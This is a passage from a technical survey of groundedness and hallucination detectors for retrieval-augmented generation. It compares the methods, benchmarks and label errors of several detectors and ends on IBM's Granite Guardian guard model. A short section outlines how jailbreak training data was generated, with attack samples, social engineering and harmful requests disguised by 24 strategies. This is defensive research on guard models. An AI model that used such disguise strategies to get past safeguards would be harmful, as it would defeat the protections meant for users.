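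Raising the threshold for the average to 0.8 would catch this answer but not a longer one. If the chatbot added 15 more true claims scoring about 0.97, the average would rise to 0.92, and the answer would reach the visitor with the same false claim in it.

Taking the lowest score also makes false alarms more likely as the number of claims grows, because wrongly flagging any one claim flags the whole answer. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will flag 26% of fully supported answers that contain ten claims.

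Some detectors let the developer choose a balance between false alarms and missed unsupported answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that flags an answer if the share of unsupported fragments in it is greater than a setting α. At α = 0, one unsupported fragment is enough. At α = 0.4, the detector passed every supported answer in the test, but about 27% of the answers it passed were unsupported. For a guard that is supposed to catch any unsupported claim, the natural choice is to judge the answer by its lowest-scoring claim. The developer can then reduce false alarms by lowering the score each claim needs to pass.

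### Marking the unsupported words

A detector can also avoid splitting the answer by labelling every token in it. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained two ModernBERT encoders, with 150 million and 396 million parameters, to do this. Each reads the context, the question and the answer together and gives every answer token *t* a probability pₜ of being unsupported. The training loss covers only the answer tokens:

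L = −Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

Here yₜ is 1 if a human annotator marked the token as unsupported and 0 otherwise. The detector joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a highlighted span.

LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, a dataset of about 18,000 model-written answers, summaries and business descriptions in which people marked the unsupported passages. In one example, the third quartile splits off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data according to the retrieved passage, but the model wrote "highest 75%". LettuceDetect can mark just those two words, while a detector that scores whole sentences could only flag the full sentence.

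On RAGTruth's test data, the larger LettuceDetect model had an F1 of 0.792 for deciding whether a text contained anything unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo with a simple prompt scored 0.634, and a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.839. LettuceDetect was weaker at finding the exact unsupported words, with an F1 of 0.589, and it missed 44% of the summaries that contained an error. Its main advantage is speed, since it can check 30 to 60 examples per second on one graphics processor.

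LettuceDetect's score may be partly due to training and testing on the same dataset. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) measured an AUC of 0.919 for the larger model on RAGTruth's question-answering data, but only 0.609 to 0.770 on three other datasets. Later versions cover seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic. For the new languages, a language model wrote answers with deliberate errors and marked the false tokens, so the developers didn't need human annotators.

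### Judges that explain their verdicts

Lynx, from Patronus AI, reads the question, the document and the whole answer, then writes out its reasoning followed by "PASS" or "FAIL". The reasoning can show the user what is wrong with an answer, which highlighted words alone don't. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) describes Lynx as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Its prompt doesn't allow the answer to include information beyond the document, so the answer with the true but unsupported remark about the Tokyo Olympics should fail.

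Patronus AI trained Lynx on answers from several language models, labelled for correctness. The questions came from datasets on subjects such as medicine and finance. According to *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025), Lynx outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, two leading general models of the time. Anyone who tests Lynx has to check which datasets it was trained on. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* left out Lynx's results on four datasets for this reason.

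HalluGuard itself is much smaller, with four billion parameters. It reads a document and one claim, reasons about them, and outputs a label and a justification that cites the document. Bergeron and colleagues built it for companies, such as banks, that must explain automated decisions and may need to run the model on their own computers.

They created the training data in several steps:

- They filtered 250,000 web pages down to 86,024 and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama rewrite each one in one of 18 styles.
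- The same Llama wrote one claim per document. Half of the claims were grounded, a quarter contradicted the document, and a quarter added outside information.
- Two versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, judged each claim and explained their verdicts. One had 32 billion parameters and the other 0.6 billion. Bergeron and colleagues treated the larger model's response as the better one.
- They removed cases in which the larger model disagreed with the intended label. They then kept only those in which two other language models also preferred its response, which left 75,360 pairs.

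They used these pairs to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). In its standard form, the loss is

L = L_chosen − λ log σ( log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)] )

L_chosen is the usual loss for training the model to write the better response. The odds of a response are P / (1 − P), where P is the probability that the model gives it. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The model therefore learns to imitate the better response while making the worse one less likely.

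HalluGuard's balanced accuracy was 75.7% on a version of LLM-AggreFact that includes RAGTruth, and 84.0% on RAGTruth alone. A later MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters scored 77.4% and 84.0%. The Qwen3 model of the same size as HalluGuard, but without its training, scored 73.8% and 83.7%, so the training made almost no difference on RAGTruth. The largest gain was on claims from Wikipedia, where training raised balanced accuracy from 68.9% to 80.1%.

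Reasoning seems to matter more, because turning it off lowered HalluGuard's overall score to 67.6%. Replacing ORPO with ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 48.1%, which is worse than guessing. Much of this drop may come from badly formatted output, which Bergeron and colleagues counted as wrong.

HalluGuard's results on single claims also show how hard it is to judge whole answers. On RAGTruth, it caught 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 1,396 of 15,045 grounded ones, so only 41% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. If its errors were independent and one flagged claim were enough to block an answer, it would block about 39% of fully grounded answers with five claims.

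### Tracing each claim back to the context

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks every claim in an answer twice, first against small parts of the context and then against all of it. It prompts a general language model, GPT-4o mini by default, with the context, the question and the answer, instead of training a model for the task. For each claim, it outputs a label, the matching words in the answer, and the sentences in the context that support or contradict the claim.

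The model first splits each sentence of the answer into claims without seeing the context, so the documents can't influence how it words the claims. It then checks each claim against overlapping chunks of the context and against the full context. Each chunk normally has 25 sentences and shares ten with the next. A context of 70 sentences gives four chunks, so an answer with six claims needs 24 judgments against chunks and six against the full context.

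Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with a four-sentence policy, using chunks of two sentences:

1. Only the free-trial plan is eligible for an extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

| Claim in the answer | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Combined | Full context |
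|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Not found | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once by 7 days | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Supported |
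| The trial includes priority email support | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

When chunks give different results for the same claim, a contradiction overrides support, and support overrides "not found". The claim about the extension depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4, which never appear in the same chunk, so only the second check can confirm it. RT4CHART flags the whole answer if any claim ends up contradicted or not found.

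RT4CHART had F1 scores of 0.776 and 0.845 on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth's test data. The best competing detector, a commercial one from Vectara, scored 0.424 and 0.724. On the first set, it raised no false alarms but caught only 27% of the unsupported answers, so a stricter threshold would probably have narrowed the gap.

GPT-4o mini with a single prompt scored 0.727 on the first set, so splitting and double-checking added only about 0.05. They helped much more with locating errors, raising F1 from 0.081 to 0.404. RT4CHART costs about one cent per answer, while MiniCheck costs roughly two thousandths of a cent per claim. Yu and colleagues recommend RT4CHART for regular audits, for example after a company changes its search system.

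### Where the checks break

A claim can lose its meaning when a detector separates it from the rest of an answer. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, "He was 25" can't be understood without the question about George Harrison's first solo album. Splitting can also drop a condition, so that "You can get a refund if you cancel within 14 days" becomes "You can get a refund", which the refund policy doesn't support. Yu and colleagues instruct their splitter to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may".

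Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each sentence so that it made sense by itself. The rewriting changed 11% to 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but it lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy by 0.6 points and left GPT-4's unchanged. They suspect the detectors could often guess the missing subject because the document was about the same thing. Guessing is less likely to work if the retrieved documents describe several people or products.

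Taking the highest score across documents doesn't help when the evidence is spread over several of them. Suppose one retrieved document gives Harrison's date of birth and another gives the album's release date. Neither alone supports a claim about his age when the album came out, so both scores are low. Tang and colleagues suggest joining the documents before checking, but their test data didn't contain cases that needed it. RT4CHART's second check, which is meant for such claims, raised recall from 0.655 to 0.718 on one of the two test sets but left F1 unchanged on the other.

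Documents can also disagree. If an old price list lists the price as £10 and a new one as £12, MiniCheck will accept either price, because one supporting document is enough. RT4CHART's local check would mark both prices as contradicted. Yu and colleagues found that it sometimes flags good answers when the context is repetitive or inconsistent.

Long contexts may not fit into the detector. Kovács and Recski limited LettuceDetect to 4,096 tokens, and the longest example in RAGTruth has 2,632, so their test never reached the limit. Ten retrieved passages of 500 tokens each would exceed it. If the software cuts off part of the context, a supported claim can look unsupported. If it cuts off the end of the input, where the answer is, the detector may never read a false claim there. HalluGuard's base model accepts up to 32,768 tokens, but a detector can still miss details in a long text. Honovich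 and colleagues found that every method they tested struggled with long inputs.

Splitting the context into chunks avoids the limit, but detection gets worse if the chunks are too small. RT4CHART's F1 was 0.743 to 0.777 with chunks of 15 sentences, depending on how much the chunks overlapped, and 0.830 to 0.840 with chunks of 25 or 35 sentences.

Numbers and dates are hard to check because a small change can make a sentence false while leaving nearly all its words the same. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an illness affected 100 people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew. A model summarised this as "100 passengers and 5 crew", and RAGTruth's original annotators missed the error. When Yu and colleagues relabelled the data, a quarter of the 3,540 errors they added to the annotations involved numbers or logic.

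Some researchers therefore check names, numbers and dates separately. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) find the most relevant passage for each of these details and compare the two. One part of the score is the overlap between the numbers N(s) in the answer's detail and the numbers N(e) in the passage:

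|N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|

The worst detail determines the answer's score. Number overlap can't catch every error. In IBM's example about the Warhol film, the false screening date is the filmmaker's date of birth, which appears in the context. If the detector picked the sentence about his birth as the relevant passage, the numbers would match. Jia and colleagues combine number overlap with other signals, including whether the passage contains key terms from the question.

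Changes in certainty are also easy to miss. For example, a source might discuss whether a student club could sue a magazine, while the answer presents the club's chances as settled. The subject and most of the words are the same, and Yu and colleagues report that RT4CHART sometimes treats the two statements as equivalent.

### What a separate guard cannot see

Most of the detectors above read only text, but Hu and colleagues' detector also uses the answering model's internal calculations. It traces how much each part of an answer depended on the context and how much on the words the model had already written. Hu and colleagues found that unsupported parts depend more on the model's earlier words. A separate guard can't observe this dependence, so it can judge whether the documents support a claim but not whether the model used them.

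Ridder and colleagues add a small network to the answering model. The network reads the model's internal state at each token and estimates whether the token is unsupported. It has only 3.7 million parameters, so it can score an answer as the model writes it, without running a second large model. Training the network and the answering model together also improved the answers. On the researchers' own dataset, the share of Llama 2's responses with unsupported content fell from 57.0% to 13.3%.

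A developer who rents a model from another company usually can't use either method, because both need access to the model's internals. Hu and colleagues' method also requires a slow calculation for every token the model generates. Ridder and colleagues' detector works only with the model it was trained with.

However, a separate guard may not lose much accuracy by lacking access to the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Ridder and colleagues tested their detector as a separate guard, running it on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 that read answers written by other models. Their detector had an average AUC of 0.864 on four datasets, compared with 0.749 for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, although one of the four came from the same source as their detector's training data. On a fifth dataset, which included documents that contradicted what models had learned in training,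 MiniCheck did slightly better (0.917 against 0.893).

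## What benchmarks of groundedness detection show

A groundedness benchmark is a collection of texts, each paired with source documents and labeled as supported or unsupported by them. Researchers run a detector on the texts and compare its verdicts with the labels. *TRUE* introduced a collection of the same name, and *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, both by combining older datasets. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected new answers, in which people marked the unsupported words. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) used GPT-4 to label a much larger set. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, which has much longer contexts.

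The last column gives one of the higher published scores for each collection. The rows use different measures, so the scores can't be ranked against each other.

| Test set | Size | Labelled by | Texts written by | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | About 105,000 texts | People | Older summary and dialogue models, and people | AUC 0.860, three checks combined |
| RAGTruth | 17,790 answers | People | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama 2 models, Mistral 7B | F1 0.839, fine-tuned Llama (8 billion parameters) |
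| LLM-AggreFact | About 13,000 test claims | People | Mostly language models | Balanced accuracy 77.4%, MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) |
| RAGBench | About 100,000 answers | GPT-4 | Mostly GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku | AUC 0.64 to 0.87, fine-tuned DeBERTa |
| TRIVIA+ | 3,224 examples | People | An unnamed commercial model from 2024, Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | F1 0.694, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |

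The LLM-AggreFact score comes from a later version of the collection that also includes RAGTruth.

### What each collection measures

The TRUE benchmark contains summaries, dialogue replies, paraphrases and factual claims, none of them from a RAG system. Three-fifths of the texts come from one dataset, in which people wrote claims about edited Wikipedia sentences.

The best single check in *TRUE* was the T5 entailment model, with an average AUC of 0.815. A check that compares the text with the source sentence by sentence came close, as did one that writes questions about the text and tests whether the source gives the same answers. Averaging all three scores raised the average AUC to 0.860, because the checks often made different mistakes. The AUC averages leave out two datasets, including the largest, because one of the checks had been trained on them.

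A crude method can score well on a dataset that happens to suit it. On BEGIN, a set of dialogue replies, counting shared words gave an AUC of 0.864, higher than the entailment model's 0.826. Grounded replies in BEGIN share far more words with their sources than ungrounded ones do. The same method scored 0.511 on PAWS, where many of the false paraphrases contain almost the same words as the source in a different order.

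LLM-AggreFact is closer to RAG. Some of its ten datasets contain sentences that a model wrote after retrieving documents. Others contain summaries, or claims for which someone looked for evidence afterwards. GPT-4's balanced accuracy ranged from 87.8% on one dataset to 59.2% on ExpertQA, which has questions written by experts. None of the 18 systems in *MiniCheck* scored above 60.0% on ExpertQA. An average of about 75% therefore includes a dataset on which every system did only a little better than guessing.

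For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave six models the same 2,965 inputs. The models summarised news articles, answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages, and described restaurants and bars using structured data and customer reviews. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field labelled each answer independently. They agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but only 78.8% of the passages marked within them, and a third review settled the larger disagreements.

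The annotators marked something unsupported in 43.1% of the responses, including 68.6% of the business descriptions and 29.1% of the answers to questions. A labelling rule explains some of this difference. If the data left the Wi-Fi field empty and the model wrote that there was no Wi-Fi, the annotators marked the statement as unsupported. They also marked claims that were probably true but absent from the source, and tagged both kinds separately so that researchers can exclude them.

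RAGBench covers more specialised material, including medical papers, financial reports, product manuals and legal contracts of up to 11,000 tokens. Friel and colleagues deliberately used a basic prompt that didn't tell the models to stick to the documents, but only 1% to 20% of the answers were unsupported, depending on the dataset.

GPT-4's labels agreed with human labels on 93% of answers to questions about a Jeep manual. When unsupported answers are rare, a labeller can reach this level of agreement while missing many of them. If 10% of answers were unsupported, a labeller that missed half of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the supported answers would still agree with people about 93% of the time.

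GPT-4 labeled both the training and test data for the fine-tuned DeBERTa, so the model's score partly reflects how well it imitates GPT-4. It outscored a GPT-3.5 judge on all 12 datasets. Its lowest AUC, 0.64, was on the Jeep questions, where RAGAS, a tool that prompts GPT-3.5 in several steps, scored 0.70. Jia and colleagues have since reported an AUC of 0.867 on those questions and 0.881 on another part of RAGBench, using a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

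### Errors in the labels

A detector can lose points for a correct answer when the benchmark's label is wrong. Honovich and colleagues rechecked 100 random examples from the TRUE benchmark and found 10 wrong labels. They also found wrong labels in 35 of 80 examples where the three best detectors all disagreed with the label.

RAGTruth has a bigger problem because its original annotators missed many unsupported answers. Yu and colleagues had a language model recheck the test answers, then reviewed the 1,546 cases in which it disagreed with the original annotation. They found unsupported content in 676 answers that the original annotators had passed. Their version contains 1.68 times as many unsupported answers as the original. Blue Guardrails had already relabelled 408 of the test answers with two independent annotators, which increased the number of marked passages from 86 to 865.

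Existing detectors score lower on the new labels. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's original annotations, had an F1 of 0.792 on the original test labels but 0.681 on Yu and colleagues' version. Its precision was still 0.907, but it caught only 54.5% of the unsupported answers. It may have learned to accept the kinds of error that the original annotators overlooked.

Yu and colleagues' method could favour detectors built on language models, including their own, because they used a language model to select which cases people would review. They also checked 70 of the cases the model hadn't flagged and found that more than 98% of the labels were correct. The Blue Guardrails labels come from a separate group, and LettuceDetect did even worse on those, with a recall of 23.3%.

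### TRIVIA+ and its ranking of detectors

Chen and colleagues propose seven requirements for a good benchmark:

- The errors occurred naturally, without anyone asking a model to make them or editing them in.
- People checked the test labels.
- The task involves long retrieved contexts.
- The training labels include realistic mistakes.
- The errors include both contradictions and unsupported additions.
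- Several models wrote the answers.
- The answers cover several subject areas.

Chen and colleagues examined 23 earlier benchmarks, and none met all seven criteria. RAGTruth missed only one, realistic mistakes in its training labels, although Chen and colleagues also consider its contexts short.

A detector can score much higher on errors written on purpose than on natural ones, evidently because deliberate errors have features that give them away. For HaluEval, an earlier benchmark, researchers had GPT-3.5 write wrong answers on purpose. A Mistral model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned to detect such answers, had an F1 of 0.996. The same kind of detector scored 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, both of which contain natural errors.

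To build TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues took questions and documents from five existing datasets. They kept questions for which a large commercial model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer, since such answers are more likely to be wrong. Two smaller models then answered the same questions. In the finished set, 35% of answers are unsupported, but this figure doesn't measure how often the models make errors in ordinary use, because the questions were selected this way.

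The contexts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's questions. The median is only 2,800, so a minority of very long contexts, up to 94,000 characters, raises the average. Even after two rounds of training, a label from one of the 18 annotators was right about 77% of the time, and a label that two annotators agreed on was right 89% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence.

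They then tested several detectors. SelfCheckGPT, which appears twice in the table, has a model answer the same question several times and flags an answer that is inconsistent with the others.

| Detector | Precision, TRIVIA+ | Recall, TRIVIA+ | F1, TRIVIA+ | F1, RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.601 | 0.821 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| The same judge with three examples | 0.585 | 0.848 | 0.692 | 0.628 |
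| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.629 | 0.728 | 0.675 | 0.346 |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 0.564 | 0.826 | 0.670 | 0.538 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.581 | 0.772 | 0.663 | 0.671 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.486 | 0.835 | 0.614 | 0.342 |

The plain judge came first on TRIVIA+, but its lead is small. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 0.52, so none of the six detectors scored far above that. The judge's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the supported answers. SelfCheckGPT with Claude wrongly flagged about 23% and had slightly higher accuracy (75.7% against 74.9%), so a developer who cared most about false alarms might rank it first.

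The judge's advantage over the fine-tuned model comes from longer contexts. With contexts under 1,000 characters, the fine-tuned Mistral had an F1 of 0.725 and the judge 0.712. With contexts over 5,000 characters, the judge's F1 fell to 0.621 and Mistral's to 0.504. Part of this drop may be because unsupported answers are less common with long contexts, which would also lower F1.

Long contexts can also prevent a detector from running at all. When Chen and colleagues tried ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal calculations, the contexts in 14% to 22% of TRIVIA+ were too long for it to process.

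### The effect of noisy labels

Chen and colleagues also made four flawed versions of TRIVIA+'s labels. In the first, a language-model judge replaced the human annotators, and 74.9% of its labels matched theirs. In each of the other three, about 15% of the labels were wrong. One used the dissenting votes of particular annotators to simulate poor training, another used randomly chosen dissenting votes to simulate poor quality control, and the last flipped labels at random.

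They first tested detectors against the flawed labels, using detectors trained on correct labels or on no labels. The table gives the F1 that researchers would have reported in each case.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT with Claude | Judge with three examples | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.675 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| From a language-model judge | 0.763 | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Particular annotators' dissenting votes | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
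| Random dissenting votes | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.620 |

Labels from a language model made every detector look better than it was. The judge with three examples appeared nearly perfect, although its real F1 was 0.692. The labels probably came from the same judge without the examples, whose accuracy in the main test was also 74.9%. The two versions made mostly the same mistakes, which were therefore scored as correct. Testing a GPT-4-based detector on RAGBench carries a similar risk.

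Random flips had the opposite effect and made every detector look worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that random flips often hit easy cases, which detectors get right, while annotators' mistakes tend to fall on borderline cases that detectors also get wrong.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained or prompted detectors with flawed labels and tested them on correct ones. The fine-tuned Mistral's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The judge with three examples hardly changed, because it used only three labelled answers. Random flips lowered Mistral's F1 as much as realistic mistakes did, and they report no significant difference in the results section. These results don't support the claim in their introduction that realistic mistakes, in contrast to random ones, hinder detection significantly.

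### Differences between answering models

An average score on RAGTruth mostly reflects how well a detector handles answers from weaker models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a third of the answers but only about 11% of the unsupported ones. A detector could miss every unsupported answer from these two models and still have a recall of about 89%.

Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether one simple signal works for all six models. Shen used 5,767 answers from the question-answering part of RAGTruth, of which 29.6% are unsupported. A small language model turns each passage and each sentence of the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the numbers for a sentence and a passage are similar enough, the method links the two. The score for an answer is

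(C + S + R − I) / 3

C is the share of the answer's sentences that link to at least one passage, and I is the share that link to none. S is the average share of passages that each sentence links to. R is the share of sentences that connect to the question through a chain of links. Supported answers should score higher than unsupported ones, so the supported average minus the unsupported average should be positive.

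| Answering model | Unsupported answers | Gap, similarity threshold 0.4 | Gap, similarity threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.038 | +0.019 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.008 | +0.102 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | +0.029 | +0.092 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | −0.010 | +0.094 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | +0.016 | +0.037 |

At Shen's main threshold of 0.4, the gap was positive for the three Llama models and negative for the others. According to Shen, this is because Llama 2's unsupported claims tend to differ from the documents in wording, while GPT-4's stay close to it. In one example, GPT-4 explained how to clean under a laptop's keys and added a step that the passages didn't support. The answer still got the maximum score of 1 because its phrasing closely followed the passages.

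The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for a reversal. At a threshold of 0.6, the gap is positive for all six models. The test data includes only 146 answers from GPT-4, and at a rate of 4.4%, about six of them would be unsupported. The signal is also weak for Llama 2, with an AUC between 0.493 and 0.536 for each model.

Across all six models, the AUC was 0.556. Shen raised it to 0.669 by reversing the score for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral, but the AUC was barely above 0.5 both within this group and within the group of the other three models. Most of the increase must therefore come from comparing answers across the two groups, which differ in how often their answers are unsupported.

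The study does support the narrower conclusion that similarity of meaning is a poor test of groundedness. It doesn't show that entailment models or language-model judges fail on GPT-4's answers, because Shen didn't test them.

### Answers from newer models

None of the five collections contains answers from a model released after 2024. *LUMINA* (2025) tests detectors on an extended version of RAGTruth, but the added answers come from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. These benchmarks therefore can't show directly whether detectors still work on answers from 2026 models.

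There is some indirect evidence that a detector can be useful for models stronger than the one it is built on. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to mark unsupported passages, and used it to choose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. When they chose the answer with fewer marked passages, 5.6% of the chosen answers were unsupported, compared with 9.8% when they chose at random. But they also found that detectors caught obvious errors more often than subtle ones, such as a substituted word that changes the meaning slightly. If newer models make mostly subtle errors, recall will probably fall.

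Precision also falls when errors are rarer, even if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. On TRIVIA+, where 35% of answers are unsupported, 60% of the judge's flags were correct. If those rates held on a model with GPT-4's 4.4% error rate, only about 12% of its flags would be correct. The real figure might be higher, since Chen and colleagues selected difficult questions and the judge may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary ones.

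Leaderboards that rank language models by their share of unsupported answers have the same difficulty if they rely on an automatic judge. Suppose the judge has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and a model's true share of unsupported answers is *u*. The measured share *m* is then

m = r u + f (1 − u)

If a judge has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a model with a true error rate of 2% would get a measured rate of 6.5%. A model that made twice as many errors would get 8.0%. The ranking would be correct, but both models would look worse than they are and the difference would look small. If the judge raised slightly more false alarms on the better model's writing style, the ranking could easily reverse.

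A leaderboard can correct for the judge's errors by rearranging the formula:

u = (m − f) / (r − f)

This requires people to label a sample of answers from the models on the leaderboard, so that *r* and *f* are accurate for those models. Rates measured on RAGTruth may not apply to them, since most of its errors come from Llama 2 and Mistral.

Agreement between judges is a weaker check. Chen and colleagues cite FACTS, a 2025 benchmark of grounded answers, as an example of comparing the verdicts of several language models. The answers judged in FACTS aren't public, so outside researchers can't relabel them. Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. In TRIVIA+, the judge given three examples agreed with the language-model labels on 93% of answers, but the judge and those labels each matched human labels on only about 74% or 75%.

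### Trained detectors and general-purpose judges

In 2024, trained detectors clearly led on RAGTruth. Niu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 had an F1 of 0.787, compared with 0.634 for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of the unsupported answers, but fewer than half of its flags were correct. On the business descriptions, it caught all the unsupported ones with a precision of 64%. About two-thirds of these descriptions are unsupported, so flagging all of them would have worked about as well.

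General models have since narrowed the gap with fine-tuned models. On RAGTruth's questions, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 below 0.5 in 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.617 in Chen and colleagues' test. The fine-tuned models in the two studies had similar scores, 0.682 and 0.671. Chen and colleagues attribute the general models' improvement to both better language models and a more carefully written prompt.

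Some of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent false alarms may also have been correct. With the original labels, LettuceDetect clearly beat GPT-4 Turbo on the full test set. But on the 408 answers that Blue Guardrails relabelled, GPT-4o mini with a single prompt had an F1 about twice LettuceDetect's 0.371. The two comparisons use different general models and different sets of answers, but the new labels probably explain much of the reversal, because LettuceDetect missed most of the errors that the new annotators found.

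The strictness of the labels also affects which general model scores best. Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini in RT4CHART with GLM-4.7, a stronger open model that flagged more answers. F1 rose from 0.776 to 0.887 on the Blue Guardrails labels but fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on their own labels. On those labels, GLM-4.7 caught 99.2% of the unsupported answers, but a third of its flags were wrong.

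Trained detectors are still much cheaper than general models. *MiniCheck* found that, at 2024 prices, checking the 13,000 claims in LLM-AggreFact cost $165 with Claude 3 Opus, which had a balanced accuracy of 74.1%, and $4.75 with GPT-3.5, which had 69.6%. The small MiniCheck model was more accurate than either and cost about a twentieth as much as GPT-3.5. Yu and colleagues' 2026 system, RT4CHART, calls GPT-4o mini many times per answer and cost roughly a hundred times as much as MiniCheck would for an answer with five claims.

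A developer can also use a small general model as the judge. In Bergeron and colleagues' 2025 test, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 with no groundedness training came within four points of the larger MiniCheck model on the later version of LLM-AggreFact. For short documents, speed and the need for an explanation may therefore matter more than a few points of accuracy when choosing between a trained detector and a small general model. For long documents, the large general model did better in TRIVIA+, although only one fine-tuned detector was tested.

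## Using one guard model for both failures

A developer who wants to catch both jailbreaks and unsupported answers can run two specialised detectors or a single guard model trained to do both. IBM's Granite Guardian is the main example of a combined model. In a December 2024 paper, Padhi and colleagues describe its first release as the first family of guard models to combine the usual safety categories with the three RAG checks: groundedness, context relevance and answer relevance. IBM made two versions, with two and eight billion parameters, by fine-tuning its Granite 3.0 language models.

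### One template for every check

Granite Guardian receives every task in the same template, which has four parts:

- A role. The model is a safety agent and has to judge either the user's message or the assistant's.
- The text, with each piece labelled as the user's message, the context or the assistant's message.
- A definition of one risk.
- An instruction to answer "Yes" if the risk is present and "No" if it isn't.

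The text depends on the check:

| Check | Text to judge | Text supplied for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | User's prompt | None |
| Context relevance | Retrieved documents | User's question |
| Groundedness | Answer | Retrieved documents |
| Answer relevance | Answer | User's question |

A developer switches between checks by changing the definition and the text. The same answer can therefore get a "Yes" under one definition and a "No" under another. In IBM's Warhol example, the answer with the false screening date should get a "Yes" for groundedness and a "No" for harm.

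The groundedness check doesn't include the user's question. This could cause problems with answers that make no sense without it, such as "He was 25" in the George Harrison example. IBM's groundedness example for version 3.3, a later release, also supplies only the documents and the answer.

Each run of Granite Guardian covers one definition. A system has to run it six times per request if it checks the prompt for harm and jailbreaking, the documents for relevance, and the answer for harm, groundedness and relevance.

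Developers can also write their own definitions. In one of IBM's examples, the model uses a custom definition of personal information to flag a message containing a social security number. IBM warns that custom definitions need testing.

### Training data for jailbreaks

Padhi and colleagues trained an early version of the model on 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses that people had labelled, then used it to look for harder examples among 11,000 unlabelled pairs. They wanted 1,000 pairs for which "Yes" and "No" were almost equally likely. But the early model rated only 409 of the responses as unsafe, and they took 400 of those, so they were selecting for difficulty almost entirely among the responses rated safe.

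Few of these pairs contained sophisticated jailbreaks, so Padhi and colleagues generated more. They collected sample attacks of several kinds, including social engineering, and used automated tools to produce others that worked against IBM's models and Mixtral, an open language model. They also had a language model disguise plain harmful requests, using 24 strategies one at a time or three at once.

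The harmless half of the data included prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. But the paper doesn't describe any harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while WildGuard's training set has more than 15,000. If Granite Guardian's training data contained few such prompts, the model may flag too much harmless role-play.

### Training data for the RAG checks

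For the RAG checks, Padhi and colleagues took documents, questions and correct answers from the question-answering datasets HotPotQA and SQuAD 2.0. For each example, a language model wrote an off-topic answer, a wrong answer and an unrelated question.

In the example given to the model, one document describes Peggy Seeger as an American folk singer who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was married to Ewan MacColl. Another explains that Ewan MacColl was the stage name of James Henry Miller. The question is what nationality Miller's wife was.

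| Generated text | Example | Failure it illustrates |
|---|---|---|
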